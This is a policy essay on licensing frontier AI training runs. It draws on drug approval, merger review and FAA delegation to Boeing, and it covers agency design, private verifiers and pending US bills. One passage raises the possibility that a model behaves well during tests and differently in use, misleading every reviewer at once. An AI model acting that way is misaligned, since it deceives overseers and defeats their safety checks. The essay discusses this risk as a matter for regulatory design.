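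The FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications in the first round, according to preliminary figures in the same report. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2024* gave 77% and 56% for the previous year's applications. So roughly a quarter to nearly half of applications fail at the first attempt. A company can fix the problem and resubmit, and the FDA then aims to answer within two or six months, depending on the kind of resubmission.

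This takes money. The FDA collected a net $1.458 billion in fees from drug companies in fiscal 2025. Those fees, together with money from Congress, paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff.

If the FDA misses its deadline for reviewing a new drug, the drug stays off the market. Under the 1938 drug law, however, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted its safety but had no proof that it was dangerous. She kept finding the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day period. By the time the company gave up, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the period run out. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's approval before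 a new drug could be sold.

A company that wants to test a drug on people files its plan with the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a hold. American drug law therefore uses notice and wait for the trial and prior approval for the sale. A training run is more like the trial, since it produces the evidence that officials need for the later decision. The comparison is weaker on consent, because patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part, while a stolen or escaped model could harm people who never agreed to anything.

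### Merger review

Before 1976, companies often completed a merger before the government had properly examined it. According to the *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*, published by the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, an agency could then spend years proving in court that the merger was unlawful and still fail to have it undone. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act gave the two agencies a chance to review mergers before they closed. Legislators worried about the release of model weights have much the same reason to want early notice, since a release can also be hard to reverse.

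The parties to a large deal file a notice and typically wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, they may close the deal. An agency that wants to know more issues a "second request" for documents, and the parties must then wait until 30 days after they substantially comply. To block the deal against the parties' wishes, the agency has to go to court, and judges sometimes refuse. In 2025 the FTC sued to stop a merger of medical-coating companies and lost, although the companies sold part of a business in response to the suit.

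Companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal 2025. The agencies issued second requests in 41 cases, or 2.1% of those in which they could have done so. They took action against 18 deals, including two that the companies were not required to report. Five of the 18 led to contested lawsuits. In the others, the parties settled, restructured the deal or abandoned it.

Most reported deals are routine, whereas a company files a drug application only after years of trials have eliminated the failures, so these figures don't show that merger review is ten times as lenient as drug approval. The largest deals are a closer match for frontier training runs. Of the 19 deals above $10 billion, four received a second request.

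A serious merger investigation takes much longer than the initial 30 days. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), a law firm's regular survey, puts the average at 9.9 months for significant investigations that ended in the first half of 2026. Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) gives the same figure for investigations whose outcome an agency announced, down from more than 12 months for most of 2025. Dechert advises companies that might have to defend a deal in court to allow another six to twelve months. As of the end of July, the federal agencies had not sued to block any mergers that year.

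An antitrust agency's decision not to challenge a merger does not always settle the matter. After the Justice Department cleared Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, a group of state attorneys general sued to stop it. Akin Gump found that the most common outcome of a publicly known second request in 2025 was a completed deal with no statement from the agency. In those cases, the public can't tell whether officials were satisfied or thought they would lose.

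A training law that copied only the 30-day wait would not work, because the 60-day run in the earlier example would finish long before an investigation of average length did. The second request is more valuable because it lets the agency extend the wait by asking for more information. The agency still has to know what to ask for. In February 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department introduced a longer notification form because they considered the nearly 50-year-old one inadequate. A federal court in Texas struck down the new form a year later, and the case is on appeal. Legislators could avoid a similar dispute by writing the main contents of the notice into the statute.

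They would also need larger fines. The maximum penalty for ignoring the merger rules is $53,088 a day. Leaving the example's 50,000 chips idle would cost at least 45 times that each day, so a firm with no other use for the chips would save money by starting early and paying the fine.

### Acting after the fact

Letting projects proceed without prior approval, subject to later orders, puts almost no burden on harmless ones, and legislators often start with this approach. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, the federal drug law of 1906 let officials inspect drugs and remove them from the market but gave them no veto over new ones. But under this approach the government learns of a danger late and must then overcome every check on its own power while the activity continues. Outsiders can do little to hurry it, since courts seldom order an agency to take enforcement action.

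The Trump administration has said it wants to keep this design. In July, the departing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

The practice is harder to classify. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. A firm may be legally free to release a model and still hesitate if officials who control its government contracts and export permissions have asked it to wait. Because the terms are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell what happens to a model if the officials don't respond.

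Some opponents of licensing now see unpredictable orders as the greater danger. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a June 2026 essay by writers who had warned against an FDA-style license, responded to the sudden export restrictions on Anthropic's models. It argued that unexplained orders would make companies hold back new models, and it called on Congress to write clear standards and transparent procedures. A firm can thus face more uncertainty without a licensing law than with one.

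### How the default changes the odds

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models how fallible people choose among projects. In what it calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Hierarchies turn down more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones, even if the evaluators are equally skilled in both.

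To apply the model to training runs, suppose that three public bodies each recognize a dangerous run 80% of the time and wrongly object to a safe one 10% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. If the government can stop a run only when all three object, it stops 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the dangerous ones. If one objection is enough, it stops 99.2% of them, because all three bodies miss a dangerous run only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time.

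| Rule for stopping a run | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 80% | 10% |
| All three must object | 51% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three must object | 90% | 3% |
| Any one objection is enough | 99% | 27% |

The second row shows a halt that needs the agency, a secretary and a judge to agree. The last row shows a license that needs all three to sign. The officials are equally competent in both cases, but the share of dangerous runs that go ahead falls from about half with the halt to less than one in a hundred with the license. However, the license also keeps more than a quarter of safe runs from starting.

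Requiring several licenses has a similar effect. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) describes a scheme in which Microsoft would need a license for its data center, OpenAI would need another to train a model there, and OpenAI would need a third to deploy it. If each decision wrongly refused 10% of safe applicants, independently of the others, 27% of safe projects would be refused a license at some stage. This is a reason to be careful about adding another license, though it doesn't justify merging these three, which concern different risks.

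The examples so far assume that the bodies always answer in time. If a single agency instead gets to only half its cases in time, then under free action it stops 40% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones. Under prior approval, where an unanswered application means no run, it stops 90% of dangerous runs and 55% of safe ones. Understaffing therefore lets dangerous runs through when the agency has to step in to halt them, and holds up safe runs when the agency has to license them first. Firms will complain about the delays, but the failure to stop dangerous runs may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

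The least realistic part of the calculation is the assumption that the three bodies' errors are unrelated. All three would read test results that came mostly from the firm. A court would usually work from the agency's record and hesitate to question its technical judgment, and legislators would hear from the same few experts. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that a model would behave well during tests and differently in use, which would mislead all three bodies at once.

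Suppose that in 15% of dangerous runs the evidence hides the danger from everyone. Each body still catches 80% overall, so it must catch about 94% of the rest. Requiring all three to object now stops 71% of dangerous runs, up from 51%. Letting any one of them block stops 85%, down from 99%. If the errors were perfectly correlated, every rule would stop 80%. A third body that reads the same file as the first two adds little protection and may add delay. A legislature would gain more by paying for a separate source of evidence, such as testers who can run their own experiments on the model.

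The right rule also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 1,000 runs are proposed, ten of them dangerous, and the three bodies' errors are again independent. If all three must object to stop a run, they miss about five dangerous runs and stop one safe run. If two must object, they miss one dangerous run and stop 28 safe ones. If any one can block a run, they will probably miss no dangerous runs, but they stop 268 safe ones.

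Moving from unanimity to a majority is therefore worthwhile if missing a dangerous run is at least seven times as bad as stopping a safe one. Letting any single body block a run is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous run is about 250 times as bad. In the example, computation for one run costs $144 million to $216 million, so 250 runs would cost $36 billion to $54 billion, far less than a severe pandemic. But stopping a safe run also loses whatever good the model would have done, which could be worth much more than the computation. The assumption that one run in a hundred is dangerous is invented. If only one in a thousand is, both thresholds rise about tenfold.

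A wrongful pause does much less harm than a wrongful refusal, so the two can follow different rules. A statute could let one official pause a run briefly, as with an emergency order, but require broader agreement to end it permanently.

### The dispute over prior approval

The general case for licensing is that some harms are too severe to deal with afterwards. Smith contrasts licensing with liability, which applies only once harm has occurred. Requiring prior approval also makes producing evidence the job of the firm, which already has it. The firm will answer the agency's questions faster if it can't start training until it does, since a firm that is already training has good reason to delay.

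The most obvious drawback is delay. The FDA's standard timetable of about a year is six times as long as the example run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a competitor could match the model with a sixth of the computation by the time approval arrived. Smith, who favors licensing, thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator.

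Part of the reply is that more money can make reviews faster, as the FDA's fees have since 1992. Carpenter and Ezell also observe that the main cost of drug approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. Frontier developers already run many of the equivalent tests. An AI agency would presumably also receive far fewer applications, unless it insisted on approving every small change. In fiscal 2025, companies filed 157 original drug applications with the FDA and 3,454 requests or notices about changes to how they made existing drugs. Developers revise models constantly, so an agency that reviewed each round of fine-tuning could spend most of its time on changes that hardly mattered.

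Legislators may want to treat an application as approved if the agency doesn't answer by a deadline. That would protect firms from a slow agency, but firms would then only have to give notice and wait, rather than get prior approval. It would also give a firm some reason to submit an enormous application late. A safer version would let the agency pause the deadline once, for a stated reason, or would refund the firm's fee when the agency missed a deadline.

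Licensing could also favor powerful incumbents and reduce competition, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Smith concedes that excessive rules could lock in a handful of firms. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accusing Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

Computing costs already exclude most potential entrants from the frontier, and a sensible trigger would exempt smaller developers, as merger law exempts deals below $126.4 million. But a trigger that covered capable models regardless of their computation would catch the newcomer most worth protecting, a small firm that has found a much cheaper way to train a frontier model. Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval regulation may work best in an industry with few companies, because officials can watch them all.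 The concentration that critics fear may therefore make a license easier to enforce. Public help with testing costs would do more for a small entrant than exempting its dangerous models.

The hardest criticism to answer is that officials don't know what to look for. Drug regulators have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate its frequency from large trials. For catastrophic harm from AI, Carpenter and Ezell find no established warning signs and often no basis for assigning a probability. Testers mostly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and their regulators ran stress tests but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices.

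Guha and colleagues, writing soon after President Biden's 2023 order, added that a new technology can frighten people more than it should. In 2010 similar fears surrounded synthetic biology, and the predicted disasters did not follow. They doubted that language models told would-be bioterrorists much that they couldn't find on Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good. Their doubt concerned the models of 2023 and is a poor guide to what later models can do. Three years later, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found security flaws in every major operating system. Their point about laboratories still holds for pathogens, which somebody has to make physically, but a cyberattack has no similar physical step to control.

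Ignorance also makes it hard for the government to prove danger after a run has started, so it is a reason to learn more rather than a particular reason to let firms train freely. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators might learn enough from lighter rules to design a good approval system later. Drug law developed that way. They add that European drug regulators, once more lenient than the FDA, later moved toward its stricter approach. This somewhat eases the fear that regulation drives an industry abroad, though more for a license to release a model than for a license to train one. A drug company has to satisfy the FDA to sell to Americans wherever it did its research, while an AI firm could move its training run to another country.

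Learning by experience means that some harm occurs before the rules are tightened. Congress required safety review of drugs before sale only in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people in 1937. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe AI harms could create conditions that are hard to escape. Starting with lighter rules and tightening them after the first disaster is reasonable if that disaster is likely to be about as large as the one in 1937. The case for prior approval depends on the chance that it would be far larger.

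## Setting up the agency that reviews applications

Whichever default a legislature chooses, someone in government has to judge whether a developer's evidence is good enough. The closest existing body in the United States is CAISI, which tests models that developers lend it voluntarily. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory that writes technical standards and does not regulate. CAISI has no power to refuse applications, so a licensing law would have to give it that power or set up another agency that has it.

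### Where the agency sits

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a detailed discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that would write CAISI into statute. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), it would also move CAISI out of NIST and give it a "quasi-regulatory role". The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, keeps the work in the Commerce Department but gives it to a new Under Secretary for AI Security.

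A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up a testing program for the most powerful AI systems, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers would have to take part and could not deploy a covered model, or publish it as open source, unless they complied. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Energy Department testers would attack each model with techniques at least as strong as those they expect real attackers to use. A much broader U.S. Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn's office also contains an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program".

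Senator Mark Warner has proposed two other arrangements. Under his July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a board inside NIST would decide which capabilities count as dangerous, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive a model's weights at least 21 days before release. His later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

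| Proposal | Who does the work | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI, in Commerce | Audits by licensed private verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act | New Under Secretary, in Commerce | Assessments by licensed private verifiers |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | No deployment without taking part in testing |
| Warner's July bill | Board in NIST; testers at the NSA | Weights to the NSA 21 days before release |
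| Warner's September bill | AI Safety Board | Access 45 days before release |

Only the Risk Evaluation Act makes deployment depend on going through the government's tests. The law firm King & Spalding's analysis of Warner's July bill, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, points out that a developer could release its model before the NSA finishes testing it. The bill limits the NSA's advice to "voluntary" guidance. None of the five was written to approve the start of a training run, so a licensing law would have to add that power wherever it put the agency.

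Where the agency sits matters because departments have other goals. The Great American AI Act draft lists among CAISI's purposes measuring national security risks and accelerating the adoption of AI. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly promoted nuclear power while licensing reactors, until Congress concluded that the two jobs conflicted and split the commission in 1974. Licensing went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while promotion and research went to a body that soon became part of the Energy Department. Hawley and Blumenthal would put AI testing in that department.

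The Energy Department is still a good candidate. Its laboratories own some of the world's largest supercomputers and employ people who can lawfully judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is correct. The NSA has equivalent expertise in hacking, but neither has much reason to know about pathogens. Homeland Security is another candidate because the AI Kill Switch Act would let it order emergency action against a dangerous system, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

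Commerce seems the least bad place to start, mainly because CAISI's staff and its testing agreements with developers are already there. But the statute should make safety the licensing office's only job and leave promotion to others. It should also let the office order tests from the Energy Department's laboratories and the NSA. The Great American AI Act draft would require the director to consult those departments about testing, which is weaker because a busy laboratory could be consulted and still not run the tests.

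### Who can dismiss its head

Under both the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the agency's head. Neither gives the head a fixed term or limits the reasons for dismissal, so the secretary could remove an official who refused a favored company's application. Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

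The traditional American protection is a commission whose members the President can dismiss only for a serious fault such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In *Seila Law* (2020), it refused to extend the protection to an agency with a single powerful director. *Trump v. Slaughter* put the 1935 precedent in question. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging any of the faults listed in the statute. That September the Court allowed the dismissal to take effect while it considered the case, and it heard argument in December.

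A licensing agency would write rules, decide applications and seek penalties. The Supreme Court is most suspicious of protecting officials from dismissal by the President when they hold these kinds of executive power. Drafters should therefore design an agency that could still work if the President could dismiss its leaders at will, whether it has one director or five commissioners.

A commission also can't act without a quorum. This is a weakness in a system of prior approval, because every application would have to wait if the commission lost its quorum. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022 and built up a backlog of more than 3,000 cases. An agency led by a single director with a named deputy avoids this problem.

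The statute could provide some protection against political interference without limiting the President's power to dismiss the agency's head. It could require the technical staff to write their assessment before the head decides, and require any instruction from the White House or the secretary about a particular application to be recorded in writing in the file. It could also require the President to send Congress the reasons for removing the head, as already happens with inspectors general. These requirements would make it harder to present a political decision as a technical one.

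Without a written staff assessment, outsiders cannot tell a sound decision from a favor. There is already a need for such assessments. In August, Senator Warner and four other Democratic senators complained to the administration about its unpredictable treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and its opaque standards for national security risk (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

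### Money and staff

The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2029, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The FRONTIER Act authorizes no funding. Its fees would cover the cost of registering developers, which is a minor part of the Under Secretary's work.

Suppose each technical employee costs $400,000 a year, including benefits and office space. Half of the $100 million would then pay for about 125 people for a year. At the rental prices used earlier, the other half would buy 17 to 25 million chip-hours, about a quarter to a third of what the example training run uses. That could be enough for a lot of testing, since running a model takes far less computation than training it, but not for repeating a frontier developer's experiments from scratch.

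The draft also lets CAISI charge large developers and verifiers enough to recover its costs, and spend the fees without waiting for an appropriation. If five developers split a $100 million bill equally, each would pay $20 million, roughly a tenth of the computing cost of the example run. With so few payers, an agency could become reluctant to offend any of them. The draft reduces this risk by requiring CAISI to set fees by published rule, so that a developer could not bargain over its own bill. It would be better if the rule also kept the fee the same whether the agency approved or refused an application.

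Salaries may be a harder problem than the total budget. Frontier developers pay experienced researchers far more than the government does. The draft lets the secretary hire technical experts outside the usual civil-service rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, which is a little under $300,000. It also removes the 15-person limit on NIST's hiring under an existing special authority. Some researchers would accept lower pay to do this work, but probably fewer would if the agency might soon close. The draft would abolish CAISI three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, and setting up the agency and appointing its director could take the first five months.

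The agency will have to recruit from the companies it regulates, because few other people have trained a frontier model. Warner's July bill goes further and reserves places on its NIST board for experts who are still affiliated with developers. Members must stay out of votes from which they or their employers "would directly and materially benefit". But a board that defines dangerous capabilities sets rules for every developer at once, and it may be impossible to prove that a vote that hurts a rival directly benefits a member's employer. It would be simpler to keep current industry employees off the board and let them give evidence to it.

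Bullock makes a strong argument for starting early. Severe risks might arrive within two years, and an agency cannot acquire the expertise to handle them in days or months. A legislature that is not ready to require licenses could still fund the staff who would later review applications. Those staff could practice on the models that developers already submit voluntarily.

### What the agency may demand to see

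A licensing agency needs the power to compel evidence, including from uncooperative firms. The Great American AI Act draft would undermine this power by providing that information a developer or other qualifying organization gives CAISI under its list of duties may not "be used by any Federal, State, local, or Tribal government to regulate" the activity to which it relates. This ban makes sense for a laboratory that depends on voluntary help, since firms speak more freely when their words can't be used against them, but much less sense for a regulator. The same section tells the director to refer problems that audits uncover to the Attorney General for enforcement, and a developer's lawyers would surely argue that the ban prevents this.

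A licensing statute could keep both functions by treating two kinds of information differently. The agency could refuse a license because of anything in the application or obtained by legal demand. Research that a firm shared voluntarily could be protected from that use, unless it revealed an immediate danger.

The FRONTIER Act does not expressly allow federal staff to enter a developer's premises or run their own tests on its models. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment by a verifier at any time and can read the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials, but would depend on what private companies had chosen to examine. The bill is also inconsistent about the annual compliance audit, which is separate from the verifier's assessment. One provision entitles the Under Secretary to a redacted copy on request, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted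 copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

Under Warner's July bill, the NSA would receive the weights and the software needed to run them. This would solve the access problem but create a security risk. The NSA is good at keeping secrets, but each additional copy gives thieves another target, and a central store of every developer's unreleased models would be an exceptionally attractive one. For most tests, federal staff could work on the developer's own machines, with the right to choose the tests and take away the results. An agency might copy the weights only for classified tests that it could not show to the developer.

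### How private verifiers would work

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the technical judgment to the verifiers that very large developers must retain. These verifiers would assess whether a developer's safety measures were adequate, including for models that only its own staff use.

To get a license, a verifier submits a plan describing the tests and methods it will use, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk in the models it assesses. Nobody can honestly promise that much with current testing methods. The Under Secretary might therefore take the wording seriously and license no one, or treat it as a formality under pressure.

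Because each verifier proposes its own methods, two similar models could face quite different tests. Some variety is useful while nobody knows which tests work best, but it also lets a developer look for the most lenient verifier. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). Under the bill, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, so whether the bill meets that request depends on how demanding those minimums are.

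Once a developer has hired a verifier, the developer must provide unredacted records and access to its staff and systems on request. The developer may impose security rules narrowly designed to protect its secrets, and the verifier must report any material limit on what it could see. The verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.

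If new information overturns an earlier favorable finding, the verifier must file a supplemental report within seven days. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours so that the secretary can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours run from the verifier's decision, so a verifier that took three weeks to decide could still meet the deadline.

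The bill is less clear about inadequate safety measures that do not amount to an emergency. Bullock found this weakness in the earlier draft, under which a developer could hire an auditor and open its records but perhaps not have to act on the auditor's advice. The July bill adds an exchange of written responses and penalizes failure to take part, but it still does not generally require developers to carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary might be able to add that requirement by regulation. A licensing law would avoid this gap if the agency could refuse or suspend approval when a developer had left a serious problem unfixed.

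The other weak point is that developers pay the people who check them. Developers also pay their auditors under an Illinois law, and Bullock predicts that those auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the results of the annual audit. It has no matching rule for verifiers, whose work involves much more judgment, although the Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest regulations. Nothing in the bill stops a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one.

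A lenient verifier mainly risks losing its license. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if, among other things, the verifier loses its independence, uses obsolete methods or has verified models that turn out to lack acceptable safety measures. A verifier can avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure was the developer's. This gives it a reason to put its doubts in writing, but also to list every conceivable doubt, which would make its reports longer and less useful.

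A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for death or serious injury that the victim proves, by clear and convincing evidence, resulted from willful misconduct. Some immunity is reasonable, because no small testing company could insure itself against a catastrophe. But Bullock thinks only the prospect of lawsuits would discourage developers from hiring rubber-stamp auditors under the Illinois law. Without that prospect, preventing rubber-stamp audits depends more on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licenses.

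To weaken verifiers' incentive to please developers, the agency could assign a verifier to each developer, pay it from a fund to which all developers contribute, and rotate the assignments every few years. Developers would still bear the cost but could not choose or dismiss their verifiers. Because there are only a handful of competent testing organizations, rotation would sometimes mean assigning a less experienced team, which is a real drawback in the early years.

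Industry critics have the opposite objection. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes one who called the earlier draft's auditing regime "aggressive". The burden of these audits is hard to judge until detailed rules exist, but it would fall only on very large developers if Congress kept the July bill's tiers.

### What happened when the FAA delegated to Boeing

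For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on private individuals to do part of its certification work. Under the arrangement when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the company selected its own employees to act on the agency's behalf. They checked whether parts of the design met federal rules while still on Boeing's payroll. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it.

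Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had made the software much more powerful after an early safety analysis, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. In its 2020 report, the House Transportation Committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew of the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

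The FRONTIER Act would avoid some of this. Its verifiers work for separate companies, and their reports go to the government and the developer at the same time, so a manager cannot quietly hold one back. The seven-day supplemental report addresses a problem much like the change to MCAS, where the design was expanded beyond what the analysis that cleared it had covered. But the verifier can only report what it learns. If a developer's engineers see a model do something alarming in a test and keep quiet, the verifier may know as little as the FAA did, so the developer must have a duty to disclose as well.

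The other lesson is that the agency needs its own experts. An office of 45 people could not closely examine the work of 1,500, and it relied partly on what Boeing told it to decide what to look at. An Under Secretary with few engineers would be in the same position, and the verifiers would know more than the officials who license them.

In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that taking back all the work the agency delegates would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in 2020. Among other changes, the FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it, and it must review the critical assumptions behind certain new safety features before delegating decisions about them.

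The same division would be sensible for AI. Private verifiers could run established tests, inspect security and check whether a developer followed its own plan. Federal staff should themselves examine any capability that nobody has seen before and make the final decision on every application. The law also supports this division. When the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted the role of a private administrator because the federal agency remained in charge.

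### Evaluators already inside the companies

Two developers are trying something closer to continuous inspection. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with the agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

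These arrangements may teach the government a lot about what an inspector needs to see. Someone on site every week can notice a worrying experiment that would never appear in a report written for outsiders, which is the kind of information the FAA missed. Even an agency with $100 million a year could afford a similar team of six at each major developer.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the resident examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but the METR staff have less authority. A bank must admit its examiners by law, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and it can publish a criticism but cannot make the company act on it. A statute could give federal examiners a legal right to the access METR has. It would also need to require them to rotate between companies, because people who spend years in an office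 tend to adopt its assumptions.

Federal examiners could also give unredacted evidence to the official who decides on the license, and the public version could come later. The FRONTIER Act has a useful procedure for that version. If a federal or participating state official thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary reviews it within 30 days.

### Signs that the agency is failing

A weak licensing agency may look effective to outsiders because nobody notices the dangers it misses. Legislators need measurements of its performance that they can check before a disaster.

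The Great American AI Act draft would require a yearly report on gaps in CAISI's staff. That report should count people who can test a frontier model separately from lawyers and administrators, because an agency with 200 employees is still understaffed if only eight of them are competent testers. It should also give the number of staff who left for the companies they had been reviewing.

Missed deadlines are the next sign, but their consequences depend on the statute. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers. Developers that already qualify as very large need not retain a verifier until a year after the first one with spare capacity is licensed. If the Under Secretary licensed nobody, that duty would never begin. Legislators who worried about an aggressive agency might like that outcome, but the bill's supporters would not get the verification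 they voted for.

Approval rates are harder to interpret, because an AI agency might receive only ten applications a year. If one in ten deserved refusal, even a perfect agency would have about a 35% chance of approving all ten in a given year, because no bad application would have arrived. A year without refusals would therefore be weak evidence of lax review, even if it looked suspicious next to the FDA's record of first-round refusals. The chance that no bad application had arrived would fall to about 4% after 30 consecutive approvals, but by then the agency might have been failing for three years.

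Congress could learn faster by checking whether the agency demanded further tests, required better security or reduced the planned amount of training before approving applications. An agency that has never changed anything about a training run is probably not reading the applications closely. Auditors could also plant a flaw in an old application and see whether the agency's reviewers find it. The FRONTIER Act already requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, to report each year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Congress could also ask the office to test the agency's reviewers with planted flaws.

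The statute can include a fallback in case the agency never gets started, which is the most predictable failure. If no verifier is licensed within a year of enactment, it could require developers to submit their models to the Energy Department's laboratories for testing until one is.

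## Deciding what the legislature settles itself and what it checks later

An agency can refuse a training run only if a statute gives it that power, and a developer whose run is refused will ask a court whether the statute does. Legislators therefore have to decide how much to write into the law, how much to leave to the agency's rules, and how to supervise the agency once it is working.

### Why the power has to be explicit

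Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it does something of great economic or political significance. Judges are most suspicious when officials claim a sweeping new power under an old statute. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student-loan requirements did not allow the government to cancel about $430 billion of debt.

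A training license based on existing law would face the same objection. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defense, to make firms report large runs. Requiring firms to get permission under that act would have been much harder to defend. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that an approval system for AI needs new legislation.

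The main 2026 ruling on this subject is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs under an emergency-powers law that lets the President "regulate" imports in response to a foreign threat. The Court held, six to three, that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the six justices in the majority in the tariff case disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it, while Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought it unnecessary, because "regulate" does not ordinarily cover taxation and Congress names tariffs when it means to delegate the power to impose them. The Regulatory Review's *The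 Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

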